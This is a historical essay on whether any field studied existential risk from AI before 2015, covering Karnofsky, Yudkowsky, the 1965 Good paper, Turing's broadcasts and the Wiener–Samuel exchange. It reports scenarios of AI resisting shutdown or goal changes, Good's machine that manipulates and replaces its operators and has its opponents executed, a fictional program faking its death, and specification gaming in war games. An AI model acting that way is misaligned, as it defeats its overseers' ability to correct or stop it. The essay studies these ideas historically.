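# Was AI catastrophe really an orphaned question before 2015?

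## What it means to say that no field owned the question

In an AI catastrophe, artificial intelligence (AI) systems cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. The danger of this is often called existential risk from AI. Few people have the time or training to work through the arguments about it themselves, so part of the debate is about whose view everyone else should adopt. AI researchers look like the obvious choice, since they build the systems, and until about 2015 few of them voiced any concern. Some people who trust their own judgement on the danger over that of AI researchers reply that the question was orphaned before about 2015, meaning that no field treated it as its job to ask whether advanced AI could destroy or disempower humanity. They conclude that there was no expert verdict to defer to.

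### The basic argument for AI catastrophe

Some AI researchers hope to build systems that learn from experience as broadly as people do and outperform them at most cognitive tasks. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that few researchers would confidently put the chance of success near zero. Such a system would pursue whatever goal its designers had given it, and designers easily give the wrong one. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible will, if it can empty its own container, keep dumping the same dirt and cleaning it up again, though its owner wanted a clean floor. No proof can rule out this kind of mistake, because nobody has a formal definition of "desirable" to check the instruction against. The owner can notice the problem and fix the vacuum cleaner, but a system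 more capable than its owners would be harder to fix. It would do worse at its present goal if they changed that goal or switched it off, so it would have a reason to stop them. Once people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests, they have lost control, and extinction could follow. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. The research scientists of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the problem for longer than almost anyone, expect "an unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade, according to *The Problem*, a statement of their position. Russell and colleagues asked only for a modest investment in research, arguing that people insure their houses without expecting a fire.

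### The premise and the argument it serves

Holden Karnofsky, who led the American grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gave the plainest first-hand statement of the premise. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (2016), he concluded that no mainstream field, academic or otherwise, could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risks of advanced AI. He wrote that the risks mix technical and social considerations and don't bear on any recognisable near-term problem, and that no branch of computer science has a natural reason to study them.

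Karnofsky had at first assumed the opposite. He heard the argument for AI catastrophe in 2007 and could follow its logic, but he saw that hardly anyone with relevant-seeming expertise endorsed it. In a longer account, Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he says he inferred that the experts had strong counterarguments they weren't bothering to spell out. By 2012 he thought he knew the main one, which was that developers could build advanced AI as a tool that works out answers for a person to use, rather than as an agent that acts by itself. Then he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked in AI. He gathered that most of their colleagues had no interest in the subject or avoided it for fear of looking unserious, and did not necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing it. He never saw an AI researcher use the tool argument. By early 2015 he had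 decided that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

Karnofsky's account is fairly good evidence of what AI researchers had not discussed, because he had been looking for a reason to dismiss the danger and had criticised MIRI at length in public. It is weaker evidence that the researchers had no good reasons to dismiss the danger, because he relied heavily on conversations and on friends' impressions of their colleagues. He also read the published criticisms of the argument and found them uncompelling, but that was his own judgement of the merits, which is what deference is supposed to replace.

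Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, saw the same neglect while already working on the problem. In *Inadequacy and Modesty*, the opening chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, Yudkowsky (2017) recalls "the dark days before 2015", when plenty of people worked on making AI more capable and almost nobody worked on AI alignment, the study of how to give capable systems goals that remain safe. He asks whether he should have concluded that there was no useful work to do, since academics would otherwise be doing it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson took the book's general question to be when, if ever, one may rationally act as if one knows better than the "leading experts", and said that the question had obsessed him too (Aaronson, *Review of “Inadequate Equilibria,” by Eliezer Yudkowsky*).

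In the book, Yudkowsky argues against a family of views he calls modesty, which hold that you can't expect to succeed where others usually fail, because you may be deluding yourself about your abilities. The software developer Hal Finney adopted the majority opinion by default on most issues, and Gregory Lewis has defended a more careful version that gives experts extra weight. Yudkowsky replies that whether you can expect to succeed depends on how hard other people have looked. A twenty-dollar bill on a quiet street may well be real, but one that has lain for hours on the floor of Grand Central Station is fake or glued down, because thousands of people had the chance to take it. The stock market is like the station, because firms pay physicists well to find errors in share prices, and whoever finds one gets rich. He thinks academic research is often more like the street. In a later chapter,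 *Living in an Inadequate World*, he argues that the pressure to publish quickly and in the best journals discourages long and risky projects. If he is right, academics can neglect a good question for decades even though nobody has found a fault in it.

Neither Karnofsky nor Yudkowsky sets out the whole argument from history to deference in so many words. Put together from what they wrote, it runs like this:

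1. Experts deserve deference on questions that they have studied.
2. Before about 2015 nobody had the job of studying AI catastrophe.
3. So an outsider who differed from AI researchers about it overrode no expert verdict.

Even a modest person could accept this. Yudkowsky's main example is much bolder, since he sided with dissenting economists against the Bank of Japan on monetary policy, a subject with plenty of experts. He considers picking a side in an existing dispute far easier than becoming an expert, but an orphaned question has no such dispute.

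This conclusion also removes only an objection to the worried outsider. It doesn't support the worry, because the outsider has no expert verdict to cite either. In his 2021 essay *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky imagines a sceptic who relies on this lack of a verdict. The sceptic says that the people discussing advanced AI are few, alike and inward-looking, and asks to be called back when there is a mature field with hundreds or thousands of experts who have criticised one another and reached a consensus. Karnofsky accepts the description of the group, but answers that a field may form too late to be useful, and that people who ignore every idea without a consensus behind it will never be early to an important one. His answer is a reason to investigate the danger, but someone could accept all of it and still think the danger small.

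### Three readings of the premise

"Nobody owned the question" can mean that nobody had thought of the danger, that nobody was responsible for studying it, or that nobody competent had judged it. People switch between these meanings, and evidence that settles one may be irrelevant to another.

Founders of computing wrote about machines taking control in the 1950s and 1960s. But an old warning is not evidence that anyone was responsible for following it up. A famous mathematician can raise a possibility in a lecture, and everyone in the audience can then go back to the work they are paid to do.

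Whether anybody was responsible for the question is a matter of jobs, journals and money. AI researchers have come close to saying that nobody was. Thousands of people signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of January 2015, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, which stated that the field had until then "focused largely on techniques that are neutral with respect to purpose". They meant that it had neglected AI's effects on society in general, including unemployment and faulty cars, rather than catastrophe in particular.

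The argument about deference needs the claim that nobody competent had judged the danger, but competent people could have judged it even if nobody was responsible for doing so. A professional society can appoint a panel for a year to assess a danger and then dissolve it. Or each researcher may have considered the matter for an afternoon, seen a decisive flaw and moved on without saying so. Open Philanthropy wrote in June 2014, while Karnofsky was still undecided, that the lack of activity might come from "justified confidence that action is not needed now", or might be mere inaction in the face of a reasonable possibility. An outsider can tell these apart only by looking at what researchers said when somebody asked them, and whether they could give reasons.

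It is also unclear who counts as competent. The post *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, by a doctoral student who wants to defer to experts but doesn't know which ones, considers the candidates. AI safety researchers chose the subject because it worries them, and working on it may bias them. AI researchers at large often reject the arguments without having considered them, as their writing shows. The student is so unsure that he puts the chance of a catastrophe, given human-level AI, between 0.1% and 95%. Karnofsky objects to relying on AI researchers alone even for forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive. He compares it to asking solar energy firms or oil companies to forecast climate change, because they know part of the picture, but building a technology and predicting its course are different skills. The comparison seems fair, but it doesn't show that anyone else was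 better placed to make the forecasts.

### Two yardsticks

None of these writers says how to recognise a field that owns a question, or a verdict that deserves deference. Without tests fixed beforehand, either side could read nearly any episode its own way. A field owns a question, in the sense used from here on, to the extent that it has

- people whose job includes answering it,
- a place where they publish answers and criticise them,
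- credit for good answers, such as posts, grants or reputation, and
- continuity, so that later work builds on earlier work.

A considered verdict is a separate matter, and it requires that

- somebody posed the question explicitly,
- the judges examined the strongest arguments,
- they published their reasons, and
- they represented the field.

Scattered opinion means opinions that fall well short of this, such as remarks that individuals made separately, without examining the arguments together.

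Climate change meets both conditions. Universities and government agencies pay scientists to study it, journals publish their projections and criticisms of them, careers depend on the work, and researchers refine each other's models over decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which two United Nations bodies set up in 1988, has hundreds of scientists assess the published research on explicit questions and publish their reasons and degree of confidence. Someone who rejects its central findings based on a weekend's reading is overriding a considered judgment. Karnofsky cites climate science as an example of a field that puts a great deal of effort into forecasting.

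One can object that the standard for a verdict is too demanding, since outsiders should defer to astronomers about astrology even though astronomers never needed a panel to reject it. Well-tested theories justify that deference, because they leave astrology no room. AI researchers had no comparable theory of how machines more capable than people would behave. Their scattered opinion may still be worth something, as an engineer's hunch about an unfamiliar machine is, but it deserves less weight because it fails the standard.

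Karnofsky doubts that questions about the arrival of powerful AI suit an academic field, since they resemble "Who's going to win the election?" more than they resemble political science. Academics tend to study how things work in general and leave single large predictions to others. If so, it is less surprising that no field owned the question, and the lack of an owner is little evidence of whether experts thought it foolish.

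### Why 2015 is the dividing line

In the summer of 2014 the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book about the danger. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Karnofsky skimmed the book before its release and thought its message was much the same as MIRI's, but clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan it. Instead, public figures praised it, and Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, agreed that aligning a machine's goals with human values was a real problem. Karnofsky's friends in AI reported that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, which suggests the field had not already considered them.

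MIRI's *An Astounding Year* (2015) puts the number of people working full time on alignment when the book came out at fewer than five. That figure depends on what MIRI counted as alignment work and may be too low, but even ten times as many would be fewer than fifty people.

The Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit under the physicist Max Tegmark, then invited about 80 researchers, industry leaders and other experts to a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2–5 January 2015. Most of the programme, reproduced in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), covered economics, law and the prospects for human-level AI. One three-hour session was called "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" (an intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine ability once machines can design better machines). Its speakers included Bostrom, the Cornell AI researcher Bart Selman,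 and the entrepreneurs Jaan Tallinn and Elon Musk. The organisers kept the press out and promised not to share anyone's words without permission, although they later posted many of the slides.

The open letter followed, and *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter* (Galef, 2015) announced it on 11 January. More than 8,000 people eventually signed, among them the presidents of two leading AI associations, the founders of DeepMind, and Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the best-known researchers in neural networks. The letter calls for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, so somebody who thought catastrophe a fantasy could easily sign it. Karnofsky did not read it as a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments, even though Open Philanthropy described the conference as "a major update". The signatories represented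 the field about as well as any list could, but they had not answered an explicit question about catastrophe or published an assessment of the arguments, so the letter is not a considered verdict on the danger either way.

The Puerto Rico conference had larger practical effects. Musk gave $10 million for a research programme, of which Bostrom received $1.5 million to start a new centre. The main American AI society, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), held its first workshop on safety and ethics, and two other major conferences planned sessions on AI safety. Jobs, venues and credit for this work were beginning to appear. MIRI called Puerto Rico the turning point in a post published the day before a fundraising drive. The institute that organised the conference had as much reason to make it sound important, but the grants and workshops are documented.

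The question did not gain an owner immediately after the conference. Twenty months later, in September 2016, Karnofsky said that no field had the relevant expertise, and he was explicitly describing the situation at that time. MIRI attributed much of the new momentum to research, early summits and blog exchanges in the years before the conference, when a few small institutes already had people working on the danger.

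## Turing and Good: warnings from founders of computing, 1951–1982

The idea that machines might take over is much older than those institutes. Alan Turing and Irving John Good were mathematicians who worked together as codebreakers at Bletchley Park during the Second World War and helped to develop early computers. Turing raised the idea on British radio in 1951, and Good returned to it in papers between 1959 and 1982. So people had thought of the danger long before 2015, whether or not anyone had the job of studying it.

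### Turing's radio talk

Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, questioned the common claim that you cannot make a machine think for you. One argument for it came from Gödel's theorem in mathematical logic, which implies that every machine will fail on some problem that a mathematician could solve. Turing observed that mathematicians also make mistakes, and he thought this was an unavoidable result of their ability to sometimes find an entirely new method. A machine that thought like a person would have to make mistakes too, and learn from them.

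Turing sketched how a learning machine might work. It would start out simple, and a schoolmaster who did not know its inner workings would teach it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. It would keep a record of its past choices and their results, and consult it when making new ones. It would also use random numbers, so that its lessons would not completely determine its behaviour.

Turing discussed the consequences only in the final paragraph. He expected opposition from intellectuals who feared for their jobs, but thought they were probably wrong to worry, since they would have plenty to do in trying to keep up with the machines. He expected the machines to outstrip people soon. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he concluded, in the way mentioned in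 Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*.

Turing's argument is incomplete because intelligence and long life might make machines able to take control, but he did not explain why they would try or why people would let them. He had just described how a schoolmaster could shape a machine's goals, but he did not connect this to who would end up in charge.

Taylor and Dorin, in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), trace Butler's argument to a letter he sent to a New Zealand newspaper in 1863, after reading Darwin's *Origin of Species*. He wrote that machines were developing far faster than animals and plants, so people were creating their own successors and would one day be to the machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly as long as they needed them for fuel, repairs and reproduction, but he also imagined a time when machines could reproduce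 without help. In *Erewhon* (1872) he explained that people would go along with this because they believe it serves their interests. They put enormous effort into making machines that are better at making machines, and they give up their independence for material comfort. This could happen without any machine wanting power. It is unclear how far Butler believed this, since in 1865 he had published a different theory, in which machines are extensions of the human body and improve the species.

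Turing gave his talk on The '51 Society, a BBC radio programme, and the mathematicians Max Newman and Peter Hilton and the philosopher Michael Polanyi discussed it afterwards. Most early warnings received less scrutiny than this, but the panellists had no responsibility for the subject after the broadcast. The talk did not become a standard text. In 1996 the journal *Philosophia Mathematica* printed it in a feature for documents "otherwise not readily available".

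### Whether Turing meant it

Turing gave another BBC talk on 15 May 1951, and people who argue about his views tend to confuse the two. In the May talk he said that people would feel greatly humbled as a species even if they could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments. He said pigs or rats might also overtake us one day, but nobody worries about that because it would take millions of years. He thought that if machines overtook us at all, it would almost certainly be within the next thousand years. He called this danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and said it could certainly give us anxiety.

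Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quoted the passage as a straightforward warning, leaving out the pigs, the rats and the word "remote". *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 essay on Oxford University Press's blog, instead describes Turing as a "voice of sanity" who made fun of utopians and doomsayers alike, and it quotes him calling the prospect "remote". It omits the rest of the sentence, which takes back much of that concession. The essay also treats his mention of *Erewhon*, a satire, as a sign that the remark about pigs and rats was ironic, but the two come from different broadcasts. Its evidence about dates is better. In 1952 Turing said it would take at least 100 years for a computer to pass his test for thinking, so he did not think the matter urgent.

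Specialists have also disagreed about how seriously to take Turing's 1951 predictions. Jack Copeland, who edited a major collection of Turing's writings, dismissed them as "comic-strip stuff", and Diane Proudfoot heard "gentle mockery" in them, though with a serious edge. In *Irony with a Point*, Gonçalves (2023) replies to both that Turing was joking and also meant it. He finds the same argument in Turing's work every year from 1947 to 1951. In June 1949, for example, Turing told *The Times* that he saw no reason why machines could not eventually compete on equal terms in every field of the human intellect, and added that the best judge of a machine's sonnet would be another machine. On Gonçalves's reading, Turing was mocking intellectuals who treated thinking as their own privilege, and he hoped that intelligent machines would take away some of their power.

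Gonçalves has the better case about what Turing expected, because Turing would be unlikely to repeat a joke for five years with the same reasoning behind it. But on his reading, Turing offers little support to people who fear AI catastrophe. In a 1948 report, Turing described unwillingness to admit that mankind could have intellectual rivals as a "purely emotional" objection that did not really need refuting. He seems to have expected machines to overtake people and not to have minded much. He asked for no safeguards and proposed no research into the danger.

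Other people did ask for a response. After the *Times* interview, the Benedictine monk Illtyd Trethowan wrote to the paper urging "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from Turing's programme, and mentioned that machines might be hostile. Newman, who had brought Turing to Manchester University, regretted the row and tried to calm it with a note in the *British Medical Journal*. He wrote that the first question was how much of what we call thought a machine could imitate, and that mathematics was the most promising place to start. This was a sensible research programme for 1949, when machines could do very little, but it did not address Trethowan's concerns.

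### Good's intelligence explosion

According to James Barrat's *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good had talked with Turing about intelligent machines at Bletchley. Good first stated the danger clearly at the end of a lecture to IBM researchers in December 1958, which he published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959). Most of the lecture was about perceptrons, an early kind of artificial neural network. Good argued that once somebody had built a good enough machine, perhaps for $100 million, people could use it to design a better one, and an "explosion" would follow. Machines would take over all the problems of science and technology, and people would no longer need to work. The outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled things, so the important thing was to give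 them the aim of serving human beings.

Good also thought that people would have little warning. A mechanical brain would probably be of no real use until it was close to some critical size, and then the world would quickly go from having no very good machines to having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore thought it especially important to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, which would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. He guessed that if anyone built a really useful artificial brain within a century, it would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant it would arrive between about 1972 and 1989.

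In a 1962 essay on the social implications of AI, which Barrat quotes, Good listed milder problems. The machines would eliminate disease, which would cause overpopulation, and design efficient robots, which would cause unemployment. They would then need to suggest political and economic remedies for the trouble they had caused.

The best-known version of the argument is in Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on existential safety, credits Good with being the first to propose an intelligence explosion and quotes this later paper, though the idea was already in the IBM lecture. The reasoning goes as follows:

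1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, in all intellectual activities.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers still, and the process would repeat until human intelligence was far behind.

The first premise is a definition, the second is hard to deny, and together they imply the third. The fourth does not follow from these, because each improvement might be harder to make than the last. If every machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, then after a hundred generations the machines are nearly 14,000 times as good as the first. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, they never become more than about 21% better. Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen,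 but gave no reason to expect steady gains rather than shrinking ones. Even without an explosion, people could lose control of the first ultraintelligent machine, because it would by definition be far more capable than any person.

The argument also assumes that somebody can build the first such machine. The computer scientist B. V. Bowden said on television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if anyone could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. This was a guess, but it answers Bowden, since nobody can make an ultraintelligent person in the usual way. Good took Bowden's remark as proof that highly intelligent people could overlook the intelligence explosion. The remark suggests that at least one prominent computing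 expert who doubted the value of human-level machines had overlooked the argument rather than considered and rejected it.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat notes that people who quote the passage usually drop this condition. The condition is strange because people would rely on the machine to tell them how to control it, but could trust its advice only if it already aimed to help them. In 1959 Good had demanded that machines have the aim of serving human beings. That aim would solve the problem, but he had not worked out how to give it to a machine or how to check that the machine had it.

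Good was nevertheless hopeful in 1965. His paper opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Another author had put the economist John Maynard Keynes's value to the world at £100,000 million or more, and Good suggested that the machine would be worth a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that its value could be negative, because it might make the human race redundant. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one before the end of the century. These remarks, which he called "very real and urgent", take up only a few of the paper's more than fifty pages. Most of the rest is about memory, meaning and the brain.

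### The off switch and the proposed association

Good (1970) returned to the dangers in *Some future social repercussions of computers*. Some people had suggested standing ready to switch off the machine's power, much as Turing had mentioned in his May broadcast. In a passage that Luke Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good described how the machine could get round this. It first recommends hiring older men who aren't worried about losing their jobs to operate it, and paying them well. Later it replaces them with robots. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed.

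An off switch protects people only while somebody is willing and able to use it, and in Good's story the machine gradually comes to choose its own operators. It needs no weapons at the start because its owners habitually take its advice, and its early recommendations look like ordinary good management. The owners could block this route by refusing advice about the machine's operators, but they would also have to anticipate every other route open to an opponent cleverer than they are. Good concluded that people must watch the "motivation" of machines, as they should with politicians. He assumed without argument that the machine wants to stay on, but having a goal to pursue would give it a reason to.

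Good then proposed that somebody start an association to consider the matter. He argued that even if an ultraintelligent machine was unlikely to arrive soon, its effects, good or bad, would be so enormous that it was not too early to think about them. He hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the implications and safeguards by 1980.

No such association seems to have formed. Muehlhauser records the proposal but no result. He was listing ideas rather than organisations, so he could have missed a club that met a few times, but an association that published on the subject for years would be harder to miss. The small groups that later did such work date from 2000 onwards. The discussion had not gone far by Good's deadline either. In 1982 Good wrote that philosophers were still nowhere near solving the problems behind the design of an ethical machine, and that one could not rule out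 building an ultraintelligent machine first and asking it for the solutions. This has the same defect as relying on a docile machine to explain how to control it, since people would have to trust the answers of a machine whose ethics they had not yet settled.

### Who built on whom

Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, compiled a timeline of new ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe. Its thirteen dated entries, from 1863 to 1993, already contain much of the later debate. In Jack Williamson's novelette *With Folded Hands* (1947), machines ordered to protect people from harm interfere in every part of life and lobotomise anyone who resists. A writer named Cade argued in 1966 that nations would hand their decisions to machines for fear of being dominated by rivals who had already done so. In Thomas J. Ryan's novel *The Adolescence of P-1* (1977), a program fakes its own death to gather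 strength in secret. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threaten our existence but that we have little choice about building them, because a culture needs to grow quickly to survive plagues, asteroids and other disasters. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued in 1993 that a machine thinking a million times faster than the people confining it would soon talk its way out.

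Muehlhauser concluded that the ideas "grew and mutated" as they passed from mind to mind. His dates and quotations show that many people had these ideas, but don't by themselves show that the ideas passed between them. Many of the cross-references in the timeline are his own pointers to later work, not evidence of what the original writers had read. There are some real links. Turing named Butler in a talk, though Muehlhauser's quotation stops just before the name. Julius Lukasiewicz wrote in 1974 that the survival of man may depend on an early ultraintelligent machine, which repeats Good's opening sentence but adds "may". Vinge, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), quoted Good and complained that he "does not pursue its most disturbing consequences". That is fair to the 1965 paper, but in 1970 Good had described machines executing their opponents and people becoming extinct,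 so Vinge had probably not read the later article or had forgotten it.

Good cited almost nobody on this subject. His 1965 paper refers readers to three of his own earlier pieces for the intelligence explosion, the first a book review from 1951. Its list of more than a hundred references omits Turing, Butler and Norbert Wiener, who had published a warning in 1960. Good remarked that the point came up surprisingly seldom outside science fiction, and novelists do seem to have had the stronger tradition. Taylor and Dorin trace Butler's themes through E. M. Forster, who acknowledged the debt, to the American pulp magazines of the 1920s and 1930s. Four of Muehlhauser's thirteen entries have a play, a novelette or a novel as their main example, and three of the others are by Good.

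A reader objected that the timeline was cherry-picked because it left out the clever people who doubted the idea. Muehlhauser asked for criticisms published before 1993, and the objector replied that nobody bothers to criticise an idea until it becomes popular. If so, we can infer little from the lack of early rebuttals about whether experts agreed with Good, but they also had not published reasons for disagreeing. Muehlhauser himself said the timeline was incomplete. It omits Wiener, whose warning did draw a published reply.

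### Nobody's job

There is no sign that any employer expected Turing or Good to study machines taking control. Turing was a reader in mathematics at Manchester when he gave his talks. Good was working for the Royal Naval Scientific Service when he lectured at IBM, and for an Oxford college and a computer laboratory when he wrote the 1965 paper. From 1967 he was a professor of statistics at Virginia Tech. Good's call for an association also suggests that his colleagues weren't already doing this work, since he knew the subject as well as anyone and would probably not have asked for one if they were.

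Good also had no regular place to publish on the subject. His papers appeared as an IBM research lecture, a chapter in a book of scientific speculations, a long article in a computing annual and a contribution to the first issue of an environmental journal. Few people would have come across all four, and a critic of one had no obvious place to reply. The closest thing to a continuing forum in Muehlhauser's account is the extropians mailing list, which began in 1991 and whose members had agreed to keep their early discussions private.

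Good returned to the question for more than twenty years and built on his earlier writing, so the work had some continuity. But it depended on one man's interest, and researchers seem to have done little with it apart from a 1972 conference that used it. A worried outsider also can't treat the founders' warnings as the missing expert verdict on AI catastrophe. Turing wrote only a few sentences about machines taking control and was cheerful about it, while Good thought in 1965 that humanity needed an ultraintelligent machine to survive.

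Good had changed his mind by 1998, when the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biographical note. In it, he recalled his old sentence about the survival of man and wrote that he now suspected "survival" should be "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. According to Barrat, nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony.

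## Norbert Wiener's warning of 1960 and Arthur Samuel's reply

AI researchers seem to have paid little attention to Good's warnings, but one of the best known among them, Arthur Samuel of IBM, answered a similar warning from Norbert Wiener within months. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and later writers count him as a founder of computer ethics. He gave the warning in a lecture at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago on 27 December 1959. The association's journal, *Science*, printed it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), and Samuel replied in the same journal on 16 September. Samuel had written a program that learned to play checkers (draughts), and checkers programs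 of this kind were Wiener's main evidence that a machine could surpass its maker.

### Wiener's argument

Wiener thought that machines already surpassed their designers in some respects, which could make them dangerous as well as effective. He rejected the belief, which he attributed to the man in the street, that nothing can come out of a machine unless somebody has put it in. He also rejected the conclusion people drew from it, that a machine must always remain subject to its maker, who could step in whenever he liked. That conclusion had led them to laugh at Butler's prediction that machines would take control.

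He explained how this happens in checkers. A simple program scores every legal move and plays the one with the highest score. In the simplest case, the score is a weighted sum of factors such as pieces won or lost and freedom to move. If the weights never change, a trick that beats the program once will beat it again. A learning program periodically reviews the record of past games, works out which weights would have best fitted the won games, and plays on with those weights. The programmer chooses the factors and the method of revising the weights, but not the weights the program ends up with.

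Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of playing and training, such programs could clearly beat the people who had programmed them. They were still clumsy in the endgame, because most used the same strategy throughout the game. Chess programs played only like respectable amateurs, though some of his friends in the field expected master-level play in 10 to 25 years.

A machine that outplays its programmer at checkers is harmless, but Wiener thought machines could be dangerous because of their speed. He granted that people may eventually be able to understand anything a machine does, but they may get there long after the machine has finished. A driver who sees a wall too late understands the situation and still hits it. So a machine can escape people's control just by acting faster than they can follow, even if it isn't more intelligent than they are.

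An off switch only helps if somebody knows when to use it. Wiener compared the owner of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia. The patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he can't stand up because he can't sense where his limbs are or tell when he is about to fall. Turing had spoken of turning off the power at strategic moments, but Wiener's point was that people may not recognise those moments until they have passed.

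Wiener drew the last part of his argument, about the machine's purpose, from stories in which magic grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's *The Monkey's Paw*, a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after machinery kills his son at work. Wiener expected similar results wherever people share a task with something foreign to them and do not fully convey what they want. If they can't interfere with a machine once it has started, he wrote, they had "better be quite sure that the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire.

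Wiener had been giving this warning for more than a decade. In 1949 he drafted an essay for the *New York Times* that used the same fables, but the newspaper never ran it. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*, he expected machines to do what people asked for rather than what they should have asked for.

### The bottle factory and the war game

Wiener gave two examples of a machine that follows its instructions literally. In the first, somebody programs an automatic bottle factory for maximum productivity. The factory makes an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have switched the factory off at any time, but he didn't know he needed to. He had also asked for as many bottles as possible when he wanted a profit.

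Wiener's second example is nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would help decide when to launch nuclear weapons. They couldn't learn from real nuclear wars, because fighting enough of them would probably wipe out humanity, and the weapons would change too quickly for past experience to be useful. So programmers would have to train the machines on war games, as armies already train their officers. A war game needs a rule for deciding who has won. Suppose the rule gives many points for destroying enemy missiles and takes away only a few for losing one's own cities. A machine that learns to maximise its score may then settle on a policy that wins what Wiener called a "nominal victory on points" but destroys the country it was supposed to defend.

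The war game is a much stronger example. Bottles pile up slowly, and the owner could have found out by visiting his warehouse, so inattention ruined him as much as speed did. Nuclear war left far less chance to correct a mistake. Hong (2004) explains in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that an American president had two or three hours before bombers reached the point of no return, but with missiles he had only a few minutes to decide and no way to recall them. Under those conditions, a mistake in the scoring rule could kill nearly everyone. This route to AI catastrophe needs only a fairly simple machine, but it also needs people who are willing to hand over the decision, and they could refuse.

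The machine doesn't resist anyone in either example. Wiener came closest to the idea of resistance when he compared machines to slaves. Owners want a slave to be both intelligent and subservient, but Wiener thought the two don't go together, and he supposed that many clever Greek slaves must have dominated less intelligent Roman masters. As machines became more capable, he thought, the catastrophe that Butler had foreseen came "nearer and nearer". The slave comparison is the weakest part of the article, because a slave has interests of his own before anyone buys him, and Wiener did not explain where a machine would get any. He also expected the brain to remain better than the machine at some level of thinking for a long time.

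### Samuel's refutation

Samuel gave his reply the title of Wiener's article and added "A Refutation". In its central passage, which appears with some cuts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine is not a genie, does not work by magic and has no will. Apart from the occasional malfunction, only what has been put into it comes out. Samuel was thus defending the belief that Wiener had attributed to the man in the street. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are those of its programmer, or else "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer also specified. In his view, anyone who disagreed had to believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

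Samuel gave a fuller version of his reply to *Fortune* magazine four years later. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964) reports his view that programs would one day modify their own rules, modify the way they modified them, and instruct one machine to design and build a more powerful one. Good had expected an intelligence explosion from that last step. Samuel thought people would stay on top, because a machine could do none of these things until somebody showed it how, and that would require people to understand thinking better than they did. He held that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes more intelligence than the machine will have.

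Samuel allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that acted independently of people. He thought building one was about as likely as every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck supported this by citing an estimate that copying the brain would cost more than $1 quintillion, at five cents a cell and one cent a connection. That total is right only if each of the brain's 10 billion cells connects to all the others. But the article gives an average of 100 connections per cell, which would bring the cost to about $10.5 billion, roughly a hundred-millionth of the estimate.

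### Whether the refutation answers Wiener

Samuel did answer Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves. If a machine's aims all come from its programmer, it has no hidden interests that might turn it against its master, and Wiener had given no reason to think otherwise. This was worth saying in 1960, when newspapers ran headlines such as "Machines That Think Held Evil".

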